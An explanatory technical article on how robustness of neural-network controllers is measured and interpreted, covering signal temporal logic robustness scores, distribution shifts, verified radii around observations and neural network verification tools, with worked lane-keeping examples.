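# Robustness measures for learned controllers and how to interpret them

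## What is a learned controller, and what does "robust" mean for one?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a physical system and gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Such programs balance walking robots, move robot arms and pilot drones. AI agents have also begun to fly full-sized military aircraft. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that one was controlling an F-16 fighter jet in test flights under human supervision. A controller is robust if it keeps working when conditions change, for example when the wind picks up, a sensor drifts or a motor wears. A robustness measure is any number that someone reports as evidence of this.

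There are many robustness measures, and they are not interchangeable. Control engineers worried about robustness long before their field used neural networks, and they often use the word in a strict sense: a controller is robustly stable if it stabilises every member of a stated set of possible systems. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) give that definition in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, after warning that robustness "can have very different meanings". It may refer to outside disturbances, imperfect hardware, or uncertainty about the process itself.

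### The control loop

Engineers call the system under control the plant, even when it is an aircraft or a robot arm. At each time step, the controller receives an observation, such as a set of sensor readings or a camera image, and returns an action, such as a motor voltage. The function from observations to actions is called the policy. The controller and plant form a closed loop because each action changes the plant, which then produces the next observation.

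Reinforcement learning researchers say "agent" and "environment" where engineers say "controller" and "plant". *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, treats these terms as equivalent. It counts a robot's motors, linkages and sensing hardware as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. Motor wear is therefore a change in the plant, even though the motor is inside the robot.

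A system with a single number for its state is enough to show most of what matters:

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), with the controller u(t) = −0.2x(t).

For example, x could be a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane and u a steering correction. Without correction, the distance grows by 10% at each step, so a distance of 1 becomes 2.59 after ten steps. With the controller, the two equations combine into x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), and a distance of 1 shrinks to 0.35 over the same ten steps.

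The rule u = −0.2x gives −0.2 at x = 1 whatever the plant is, which makes this an open-loop property. Whether −0.2 is a good action depends on the plant's 1.1. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) separates networks "in isolation" from what it calls neural feedback loops for the same reason. In a loop, the network's output affects its next input, so any slack in an estimate of the output compounds over time.

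### Training, and why tests cannot cover everything

In reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a number, the reward, to every step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a run. (Some versions give later rewards less weight.) Suppose the reward in the lane example is minus the square of the new distance. Over ten steps from x = 1, the controller's return is about −3.7, while doing nothing gives about −33. A training algorithm tries actions, measures the returns, and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected return. With this reward, training would move towards u = −1.1x, which brings the vehicle to the middle in a single step. It would produce a gentler controller like u = −0.2x only if the reward also penalized large corrections.

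The other common method is imitation, in which the algorithm fits a function to pairs of observation and action recorded while an expert drives. Either method has to find only one number in the lane example, but it may have to find millions for a neural network.

A controller that earns a high return in training is not necessarily robust. Turchetta and colleagues cite a classical result that the linear quadratic Gaussian regulator, a standard design for noisy linear systems, can be optimal for its task and yet arbitrarily close to instability. They also give the example of a drone that learns to fly indoors and is later sent outdoors by its owner, in the wind and carrying a payload.

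Testing a controller on every possible input would take too long. Six sensors with a thousand distinguishable readings each make 10^18 combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need more than 30,000 years. A camera would add vastly more combinations. Formal verification uses mathematical proof and can cover infinitely many states at once, but *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that autonomous systems are often too complex for it, and that real-world tests can be too dangerous. Testing therefore relies heavily on simulators. According to researchers at the Stanford AI Lab, methods that look inside the system can give high confidence but do not scale to the large networks used in practice, while methods that treat it as a black box scale better but give up formal guarantees.

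### When a measure becomes a heuristic

A proof of robustness covers the conditions named in it. A test record covers the runs it contains and, if the testers sampled properly, the probability distribution from which they drew those runs (the tested distribution). People usually go further and take the result as a reason to expect good behaviour in a different wind, on another aircraft, or next year. Used this way, the result is a heuristic for behaviour nobody has observed, and relying on it means assuming that the new conditions resemble the old ones in whatever respect matters.

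The lane example shows how much can depend on that assumption. A second controller might also apply u = −0.2x when x is between −1 and 1, but have the wrong sign outside that range and apply u = +0.2x. If both controllers start from the same point between −1 and 1, their runs are identical because neither leaves the range, so any figure computed from those runs is the same for both. If they start at 1.5, the first vehicle returns to the middle, while the second's error grows by a factor of 1.3 at each step until the vehicle leaves the road.

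Extrapolation is still legitimate. Engineers do it all the time, and sensible training is unlikely to produce a controller like the second one. But that judgement comes from knowledge of the training method and the plant, not from the test figure.

### The five parts of a robustness claim

Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, define robustness as a given property of a given system remaining unchanged under a given set of perturbations. The word means little until all three are specified. *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) illustrates this with the question "Are bacteria robust?", which nobody can answer without knowing the species, the behaviour in question (such as growth or movement) and the change (such as heat, pressure or lack of food). Few properties stay exactly the same,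 so a usable definition also needs a tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, call a target robust if no intervention within a stated domain moves it by more than a stated amount.

For controllers it is convenient to have five blanks.

1. The property is what must hold during a run. "x never leaves the range from −1 to 1" is one property and "x settles at zero" is another, and a controller may have the first without the second.
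2. The starting conditions are the states, goals and surroundings from which runs begin.
3. The perturbation set contains the changes to observations, actions or plant that the claim covers.
4. The model of the plant is the thing to which the claim refers, whether a set of equations, a particular simulator or a physical machine. The perturbations are departures from it.
5. The strength is either "always" or "with probability at least p, at confidence c". Confidence c means that the same test procedure, repeated many times from scratch, would produce a true statement in at least a fraction c of the repetitions.

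With all five in place, we can make a complete but limited robustness claim about the lane controller. The model is the lane equation, the sensor can err by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the coefficient 1.1 can vary between 1.05 and 1.15. Under these conditions, if x starts between −1 and 1, it always stays in that range. This is because the loop multiplies x by at most 1.15 − 0.2 = 0.95 and the sensor error adds at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the size of x never exceeds 0.95 + 0.02 = 0.97 after a step. The controller is robust only under these conditions, and the claim does not cover a coefficient of 1.3, for example.

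The common claim that "the policy is 95% robust" could mean that 95% of test runs succeeded, that the policy kept 95% of its usual return under some disturbance, or that a proof succeeded for 95% of a sample of observations. If it means that the drone succeeded in 950 of 1,000 test runs, the full claim might be that the drone stays within two metres of the target for a minute with probability at least 0.937, at 95% confidence, in a given simulator, from hovering starts drawn uniformly within one metre of the target, with a payload of up to 200 grams and gusts drawn from a stated wind model. The short version leaves out all five parts, and its 95% is slightly higher than the lower bound that the runs support. The full version also makes clear that the claim applies only to simulation.

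The property is perhaps the easiest part to leave vague. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for training robust controllers, included a task in which a simulated robot arm worked a drawer. Two of the training methods reached the same task performance, 99.6%, but 84% of runs stayed within the limit on joint strain under one method and none did under the other. The two controllers are equally good if the property covers only task performance, but not if it also covers joint strain.

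### Changed observation, changed plant, changed situations

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an orderly way to say what has changed. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

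Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. A distribution shift is a difference between the tested distribution and the conditions met in use, and it must come from at least one of the factors. Three of the factors concern the world around a finished controller, and they have quite different effects in the lane example.

A changed observation alters p(o | s), so the same state looks different. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) − 0.02. The vehicle stays on the road but settles at −0.2 instead of zero, off the middle by twice the sensor's error.

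A changed plant alters p(s′ | s, a), so the same action in the same state has different results. If the coefficient rises from 1.1 to 1.25, the loop multiplies x by 1.05 at each step, and the vehicle slowly drifts away from zero unless it starts exactly there. Weak motors and delays between command and movement also count as plant changes, since they lie outside the controller.

When the distribution of situations changes, the sensor and plant stay the same, but runs begin from other states or with other goals. The change is in p(s) at the start of a run. The controller with the wrong sign beyond 1 fails under this change alone. Wibowo and colleagues rightly limit the category to the start of a run, because a change in the plant can also take the vehicle to states that no test visited, as happens when the coefficient is 1.25.

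The two remaining factors need less attention. Changing the reward changes a finished controller's score but not its behaviour. Compressing the network or moving it to hardware with lower numerical precision changes p(a | s, o). Strictly speaking, this produces a different controller, so a certificate for the original may not apply to it.

Changes can also mask one another. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and whose camera shows its position correctly. That probability then falls to 0.3 and the camera image becomes mirrored, so the agent still appears to start on the left 70% of the time. Someone who watched only the observations would notice nothing until the agent moved.

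The distinction matters because tolerance of one change is weak evidence of tolerance of another. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy that takes in camera images and instructions in words on putting a battery into a computer mouse. The policy kept 95% of its normal performance under the strongest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. The size of the change did not predict the loss either, since the brightness setting altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did but barely reduced performance. A report that the policy "retains 95% of its performance under shift" would be true of the gravity result but would hide the loss under blur.

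Labels for kinds of change vary between works, so it helps to look at the mechanism behind each label. Chen and colleagues, for example, class both image blur and moved goals as "semantic shift", although blur acts on the observation and a moved goal is a new situation. In their comparisons, the kind of change a training method was designed to handle also did not reliably predict where the method performed best.

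### The families of measure

The common measures fill the five blanks in different ways. The robustness score of a recorded run is the signed margin by which the run satisfied or violated a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A verified radius is a distance around one observation within which the network's output provably stays acceptable. A certified reward is a lower bound on the controller's return while an attacker alters its observations within set limits. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the closed loop could enter. A stability margin is how much the gain or timing of the loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. A failure rate is the share of test runs that violated the specification, ideally reported with a statistical bound. Falsification is a directed search for a run that violates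 the specification, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

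## What does the robustness score of a recorded run measure?

The robustness score of a recorded run is the signed margin by which the run met or missed a written requirement. The recording might be, for example, a vehicle's position every tenth of a second. Computing the score doesn't require a model of the plant or access to the neural network, so it works for any controller whose runs can be recorded.

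### Requirements as formulas

Engineers often write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. Its basic statements, called predicates, each compare a number with zero at one moment. For example, "the vehicle is within 1 metre of the middle of the lane" becomes 1 − |x| ≥ 0, where x is the vehicle's offset from the middle in metres. Engineers combine predicates using "not", "and" and "or", and using operators that refer to time. "Always" requires a statement to hold at every moment of a stated interval, and "eventually" requires it to hold at at least one moment of the interval. "Until" requires one statement to hold up to the moment when another becomes true.

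The lane controller from the previous section multiplies the vehicle's distance from the middle by 0.9 at each step. A specification for it might be that, over ten steps, the vehicle always stays within 1 of the middle and eventually comes within 0.4 of it:

G[0,10](1 − |x| ≥ 0) ∧ F[0,10](0.4 − |x| ≥ 0).

Here G ("globally") stands for "always", F ("finally") for "eventually" and ∧ for "and".

Ordinarily, such a formula is either true or false of a run. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, argued that this leaves out important information about how narrowly a run satisfies the formula. In their example, a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. They plot two signals that meet this requirement, but one barely does, and a little added noise makes it fail. They therefore replaced true and false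 with distances, using metric temporal logic. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, set out the same rules for the closely related signal temporal logic, with an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the recording.

| Part of the specification | Its score |
|---|---|
| A predicate h(x) ≥ 0 | The value of h(x) at that moment |
| Not P | Minus the score of P |
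| P and Q | The smaller of the two scores |
| P or Q | The larger of the two scores |
| Always P | The smallest score of P in the interval |
| Eventually P | The largest score of P in the interval |

Suppose the lane vehicle starts at 0.8. It is furthest from the middle at the start, so the "always" part scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. After ten steps its distance is 0.279, so the "eventually" part scores 0.4 − 0.279 = 0.121. "And" takes the smaller of the two scores, so the run scores 0.121.

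### What the sign and the size guarantee

A positive score means that the run satisfied the specification, and a negative score means that the run violated it. Logicians call this property soundness. A score of zero is inconclusive because the distance to a boundary doesn't indicate which side the boundary itself belongs to. For example, at x = 0 the statements "x ≥ 0" and "x > 0" both score zero, but only the first is true. Some authors count zero as a pass, so checking the convention is useful when a report lists scores near zero.

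Fainekos and Pappas also proved that if the score is positive, any signal that differs from the recorded run by less than the score at every moment also satisfies the specification. If the score is negative, any signal that differs from the run by less than the score's absolute value at every moment violates the specification. For the lane vehicle, any record of positions that differs from this one by less than 0.121 at each step is also a success.

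The tube property holds only if the value of each predicate changes no faster than the signal does, a condition people often forget. A signed distance to the boundary of the allowed region meets this condition, and *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) includes a proof that the scores of two runs then differ by at most the largest distance between the runs. But the language allows any function, so an engineer could write 1 − x² ≥ 0 instead of 1 − |x| ≥ 0, which is true in the same cases. At x = 0.8 the squared version scores 0.36, yet a vehicle 0.3 further out, at 1.1, has left the allowed range. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if each predicate changes by at most L times the change in the signal, so does the score. The radius that the score guarantees is then the score divided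 by L.

Even with proper distances, the score can understate the true margin, which is the distance to the nearest signal that would change the verdict. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at zero and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Each alternative holds with a margin of 1, so the score is 1. But the two ranges together cover −2 to 2, so the true margin is 2. For the same signal, the requirement "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0" has a score of zero, even though no signal can violate it. The understatement comes from "or", "eventually" and "until". For a satisfied requirement built only from "and" and "always", the score equals the true margin.

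### The tube is around the record, not around the loop

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) describes the true margin as the amount of noise that can be added to a signal before the verdict changes. This noise is added to the finished recording, so it differs from sensor error, which in a closed loop also affects later states.

Suppose the lane vehicle's sensor reads 0.1 too low at every step, which is less than the score of 0.121. The loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.02, and after ten steps the vehicle is at 0.409 instead of 0.279. It never comes within 0.4 of the middle, so the run fails. Each sensor error is smaller than the radius of the tube, but by the tenth step the errors have moved the vehicle by 0.130, which is larger than the radius. The run still succeeds with a constant sensor error of up to about 0.093.

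Das and colleagues call this second quantity resilience. It is the largest disturbance under which the system, starting from a given state, still satisfies the specification. Computing it requires the plant's equations, or at least a bound on how far a disturbance can push the run.

Fainekos and Pappas point out that if all runs from nearby starting points stay within some distance of the recorded run, and the score is larger than that distance, then all of them satisfy the specification. Two runs of the lane vehicle that start 0.1 apart only get closer together. The recorded run from 0.8 is therefore enough to show that every run starting from 0.68 to 0.92 satisfies the specification, as long as the lane equation is right.

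The score of a recorded run can be positive even if the agent violated the requirement between samples. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives the example of an agent whose recorded positions are all clear of an obstacle, although the path between two of them goes through it. If the agent's speed is limited, a high enough score can rule this out. For example, a robot that never exceeds 2 m/s and records its position ten times a second is never more than 0.1 m from the nearest recorded position, so a score above 0.1 m for "always stay clear of the obstacle" rules out a collision between samples.

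### The choice of units can reverse a ranking

Most specifications involve more than one physical quantity, so the minimum compares numbers with different units. Suppose a vehicle must always keep clear of a wall and stay below a speed limit. Its worst margins are 0.5 m and 10 km/h in run A, and 2 m and 1 km/h in run B.

| | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score with speed in km/h | Score with speed in m/s |
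|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.5 m | 10 km/h (2.78 m/s) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Run B | 2 m | 1 km/h (0.28 m/s) | 1 | 0.28 |

For the same driving, run B has the higher score if the engineer records speed in kilometres per hour, and run A has the higher score if the engineer records it in metres per second. The tube property holds with either unit, but it doesn't establish which run was better. With kilometres per hour, run B's score of 1 covers any change of less than 1 m in position and less than 1 km/h in speed. With metres per second, its score covers any change of less than 0.28 m in position and less than 0.28 m/s in speed.

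Changing units never changes the sign of a robustness score. But when a specification mixes metres and kilometres per hour, comparing two positive scores depends on how much distance counts as equal to a given speed. Whoever picked the units set this equivalence, probably without meaning to. A published score for a specification with mixed units is hard to interpret unless the separate margins appear next to it.

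### What the minimum hides

The score of an "always" requirement depends on a single moment. A robot that passes 0.1 m from a wall once and otherwise keeps 5 m away gets the same score as one that stays 0.1 m from the wall for an hour. Mehdipour and colleagues call this locality. They use the term masking for the related effect across the parts of a formula, where the part with the smallest margin sets the score and the others contribute nothing. In run B, with speed in km/h, the distance to the wall could shrink from 2 m to 1.1 m without changing the score of 1.

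Masking also affects failures. If a run exceeds one limit by 0.3 and another by 0.2, its score is −0.3, the same as if it had exceeded only the first. "Or" and "eventually" have the opposite bias, because they keep only the best alternative or the best moment. When one quantity usually has smaller values than another, such as clearance in metres and speed in kilometres per hour, the smaller one can determine the score in nearly every run. A test campaign may then produce hundreds of scores that contain almost no information about speed.

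The score depends only on the run's worst moment. This is partly an advantage for a safety requirement, because one collision is enough to fail and good driving elsewhere should not make up for it. It becomes a problem when people use the score to compare runs that all passed or to improve a controller, because improvements at any other moment leave the score unchanged.

### Other scores and their costs

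Normalising the margins, by dividing each one by a typical range, is the usual way to address the problem of units. This makes explicit how much clearance counts the same as a given speed, but somebody still has to choose the ranges. If 5 m of clearance counts the same as 50 km/h of speed, run A scores 0.1 and run B scores 0.02. If 10 m counts the same as 10 km/h, they score 0.05 and 0.1, and the order flips again. The normalised score also has no physical unit, so readers need the ranges to convert it back to a distance.

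Averaging addresses locality by making the score depend on every moment. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, define such a score, which lies between −1 and 1. For an "always" requirement that holds throughout, they add 1 to the margin at each of the N moments, multiply the results, take the N-th root and subtract 1. If the requirement fails at any moment, they set the positive margins to zero before averaging, so the result is negative and the score remains sound, unlike a plain average.

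Smooth scores have a different purpose. The minimum has kinks, which get in the way of training methods that follow a gradient. A common substitute for the minimum of a₁, …, aₘ is

−(1/β) ln(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₘ)),

which approaches the true minimum as β grows. The following table applies these formulas to four short runs, each with four normalised margins for the same "always" requirement.

| Run | Margins | Minimum | Plain average | Arithmetic-geometric score | Smooth minimum (β = 10) |
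|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.01, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| F | −0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.35 | −0.025 | −0.10 |

C and D have the same minimum but different arithmetic-geometric scores. However, the arithmetic-geometric score also ranks E above D, although E came within 0.01 of failing. An averaged score is therefore not the radius of a tube, because E scores 0.43 and yet a change of 0.02 at the wrong moment would make it fail. Averaging also dilutes failures. Run F, which has a single violation, scores −0.025, and the same violation in a run of a hundred moments would score −0.001.

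The smooth minimum gives C a negative score even though C never violated anything. The matching formula for the maximum makes a more dangerous error, because it can give a positive score to a run that fails. If a run misses its goal by 0.1 at each of ten moments, the smooth version of "eventually" with β = 10 gives about +0.13. A positive smooth score proves satisfaction only if it exceeds a threshold that depends on the size of the approximation error, as Mehdipour and colleagues note.

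*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one compromise, an "exponential" score that mixes the minimum with a kind of average and remains sound. By its formula, the score of a satisfied "always" or "and" lies between the worst margin and twice the worst margin, so a near miss like E cannot get a high score. The drawback is that the good moments can raise the score only a little.

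None of these scores measures how close a run came to missing a deadline. Suppose a gripper has to close to less than 5 mm within two seconds, and it snaps from 10 mm to fully closed at 1.95 seconds. The score is 5 mm, but a delay of a tenth of a second would have made the run fail. The tube property still holds, because the delayed signal briefly differs from the original by 10 mm, which is more than the score. Donzé and colleagues mention earlier work by two of them that defined robustness in time as well as in space. A margin in time is how far the run can shift, early or late, before the verdict changes. It doesn't measure distance, so a robot can be five seconds ahead of its deadline while passing a millimetre from a wall. It makes sense to report both margins.

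### One run, one score

A robustness score belongs to a run, though people often attribute it to the controller, as in "the controller has a robustness of 0.25". The same controller produces runs with different scores. For example, the lane controller scores 0.33 from a start at 0.2, 0.121 from 0.8, 0.01 from 0.99 and −0.2 from 1.2.

A random system's robustness score can vary from run to run, even against the same specification. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) gives six runs of one such system. One crosses a region it should avoid and scores −0.15, one only just misses the region and scores 0.01, and the other four score 0.25. The mean is positive, at 0.14, so a reader who saw only the mean would not know that one run had failed.

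Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, build their method around this variation. They compute the score separately for each starting state and divide the starting states into regions. They then try to change the network's parameters so that failing regions succeed. A change that helps one region can break another, so their algorithm accepts only changes that leave the working regions intact, and a formal verifier checks the result. They tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle and on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. No single score could describe either controller before or after the repair, which fixed 81.4% of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle but only 23.5% for Mountain Car.

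Anyone reporting a single figure for the controller has to say how it combines runs. It could be the lowest score found, the mean over a stated distribution of starting conditions, or the share of runs that score above zero. The lowest score is the natural target for falsification, since a negative score means the run violated the specification. A score from a simulator describes only the simulated run, and researchers have used track tests of a self-driving car to examine whether the real vehicle behaves the same way.

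### Neither a probability nor a measure of harm

A score of 0.9 does not mean that the controller will succeed 90% of the time. This mistake is especially easy to make when scores range from −1 to 1. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) defines the expected score of a random system and its probability of satisfying the specification as two separate quantities. One controller can have a higher expected score than another but a lower probability of satisfying the specification. Suppose one controller scores 0.2 on every run, while another scores 0.6 on nine runs out of ten and −0.3 on the tenth. The second has the higher mean, 0.51 against 0.2, but it fails a tenth of the time and the first never fails.

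*Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) proposes a score for traffic rules that rises with the probability of success. Computing it requires a model of the vehicle and predictions of how the situation will develop, which the recording alone does not contain. A predicate based on distance, by contrast, gives two cars the same value when both are 2 m from the kerb, even if one is driving parallel to it and the other is heading straight for it.

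A negative score gives the size of a violation as a distance in the specification's units, which generally doesn't show how harmful the violation is. Donzé and colleagues suggest that the score can help to assess how severe a malfunction is, and this seems reasonable for a single well-chosen quantity, since exceeding a pressure limit by 5 bar is presumably worse than exceeding it by 1. But a car that comes 0.2 m too close to a child scores −0.2, the same as one that comes 0.2 m too close to a traffic cone. If severity matters, the engineer has to write it into the predicates or report it separately.

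### The score as a training reward

Researchers also use the score to train controllers, because the designer can then write down the requirement once instead of inventing a reward for every step. A practical difficulty is that the score can be computed only from a complete run. In *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, Curry and Speranzon (2026) trained an agent on a grid game in which it had to be in a green square at some moment between steps 92 and 165 and, in a second version, also had to stay out of a red one. The reward was the normalised score, so the agent received nothing until the episode ended at step 195, and the training algorithm had to work out from one number which moves had mattered.

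Liu and colleagues simulated a robot that had to reach one region within two seconds and a second region between seconds two and five, while always avoiding two obstacles. They trained a plain neural network and three networks with an extra final layer, which adjusts each action to meet constraints derived from the specification. The simplest of the three used fixed settings for how strictly the constraints apply during a run, and its mean score peaked at about 0.45. Letting the settings vary over time raised the peak to about 0.6, although the mean score was negative at some points in training because the controller broke the limits on its control inputs. The third version was also trained to keep the constraints solvable, and it reached about 0.7.

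They then plotted ten runs of each controller from random starts. Both versions with varying settings satisfied the specification in all ten runs. Several runs of the plain network and several of the version with fixed settings went through an obstacle. The version with fixed settings had a mean score of up to 0.45 in training, so a positive mean does not rule out failures in individual runs. The recorded points were also 0.1 seconds apart, long enough for a fast robot to cut a corner between them, and the mathematical guarantee behind the extra layer assumes that the controller acts continuously.

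Training on the mean score can also favour a controller that sometimes fails over one that never does, because large margins in easy cases can offset a failure in a hard one. For example, a controller that scores 0.6 nine times and −0.3 once has a higher mean than one that scores 0.2 every time. Liu and colleagues add that a network trained only on the score may settle on a poor solution, and that even a network that satisfies the specification on all its training runs may fail from a starting state that was not in the training set.

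## What does a verified radius around one observation guarantee?

A verified radius is the distance around one observation within which a network's output provably stays acceptable. Computing it requires access to the network's weights but does not require running the control system. The proof does not involve the plant, so the radius is an open-loop property.

### Local robustness

Researchers call the underlying property local robustness, because it concerns the neighbourhood of a single observation. Its definition depends on the kind of action. If the controller picks from a list, such as "brake", "hold" and "accelerate", it is locally robust at an observation x with radius ε if it picks the same action for every observation within ε of x. If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, demanding exactly the same action would be too strict. The action may then move by at most a stated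 amount δ:

|π(x′) − π(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where π is the policy. The lane controller u = −0.2x changes its action by 0.2 for each unit of change in its reading, so with δ = 0.05 its radius is 0.25 at every observation.

A certificate is more useful for a discrete action than for a continuous one. If a discrete action stays the same, the plant receives the same command, so the step is unchanged. A small change in a continuous action alters the step, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) notes that the effect on the reward is hard to bound when the plant's dynamics are complex.

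The radius also depends on how distance is measured. Most verifiers use the largest change in any one input, so a radius of 0.01 allows every reading to be wrong by up to 0.01 at once. With Euclidean distance and 100 sensors, the same radius allows all the readings to be wrong at once by only 0.001 each. Engineers usually rescale the inputs first. On a scale from −1 to 1, a change of 0.01 means 0.5 m for a sensor that measures 0 to 100 m and 0.25 m/s for one that measures 0 to 50 m/s. As with robustness scores, the choice of scaling determines how errors in different quantities compare.

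### How a verifier bounds the output

Trying every observation within the radius is impossible, so a verifier computes bounds on what the network could output. When the actions are discrete, it bounds the difference between the network's score for the chosen action and its score for each alternative. If every difference is guaranteed to stay above zero, the network chooses the same action for every observation within the radius.

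A network with two neurons is enough to show the main methods:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For x between 0 and 1, both x + 1 and x are at least zero, so f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. Suppose an output of at least 0.5 is safe.

Interval bounds require the least computation of any method. The verifier starts with a range for each input and works out the smallest and largest value of each neuron, layer by layer. Here the first neuron lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. The statement "f is at least 0.5" is true, but these bounds don't prove it because the calculation treats the neurons as independent. In fact, the first equals 1 only when x = 0, and the second equals 1 only when x = 1.

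Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. On this range it subtracts x from x + 1 and gets exactly 1, which proves the statement. It loses precision only at neurons whose input can be either negative or positive. If such an input z ranges from l to u, the verifier replaces the bent ReLU curve with a triangle that contains it:

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

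If the range of x is widened to between −2 and 1, the true values of f run from 0 to 1, but linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −1/3. This bound occurs at x = −1, where ReLU(x) is 0 but the triangle allows it to be as large as 1/3.

Complete search removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases, usually with branch and bound. Here, one split at x = 0 recovers the exact range. If x is at least 0, f is 1. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and f equals ReLU(x + 1), which lies between 0 and 1.

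| Method | Bounds for x from 0 to 1 | Bounds for x from −2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 to 1 | −1/3 to 4/3 |
| Linear relaxation after one split | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| True values | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Each split can double the number of cases, so 50 undecided neurons could produce about 10^15 cases. Branch and bound avoids most of them by computing bounds for each case it reaches and splitting further only where the bounds are inconclusive.

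### "Unknown" does not mean unsafe

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), calls a method complete if its failure to verify guarantees that a counterexample exists. Interval bounds and linear relaxation without splitting are incomplete, so they can fail to verify a network that is robust, as the interval bounds did above. A complete method gives a definite answer if it has enough time, but in practice it returns "unknown" if it reaches its time limit.

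A verified radius is therefore a lower bound on the true limit, the largest radius within which the property holds. If a verifier proves a radius of 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, the true limit lies between them. If it has only the proof at 0.003, the true limit could be far larger. According to Li and colleagues, even the tightest linear relaxation that handles neurons one at a time usually certifies radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete verification does. They also report that complete verification is NP-complete and that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that complete verification would find.

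### The tools in 2026

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of queries, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A simple baseline that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting solved 1,551.

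The winner's solved queries include 1,182 counterexamples, so a solved query doesn't always mean the network is robust. The 94% also doesn't predict how often a verifier will succeed on a new controller, because participants propose the queries, and for some image benchmarks they filtered out those that a basic method could already prove. The queries do include small controllers, such as the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters.

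"Verified" results can also rest on evidence of different strengths. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds if its search for extreme outputs finds no violation, and its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". Bugs and rounding errors can also undermine results from tools that aim for real proofs. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. They hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

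### Stable is not the same as correct

A controller that always outputs the same action has an unlimited radius, because no change to the observation can alter its action. The following table compares four controllers for the lane vehicle, which drifts outwards by 10% per step if left alone.

| Controller | Radius for δ = 0.05 | Distance from the middle after ten steps, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
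| u = 0 | Unlimited | 2.59 |
| u = +0.2x | 0.25 | 13.8 |
| u = −0.2x | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| u = −1.1x | 0.045 | 0 |

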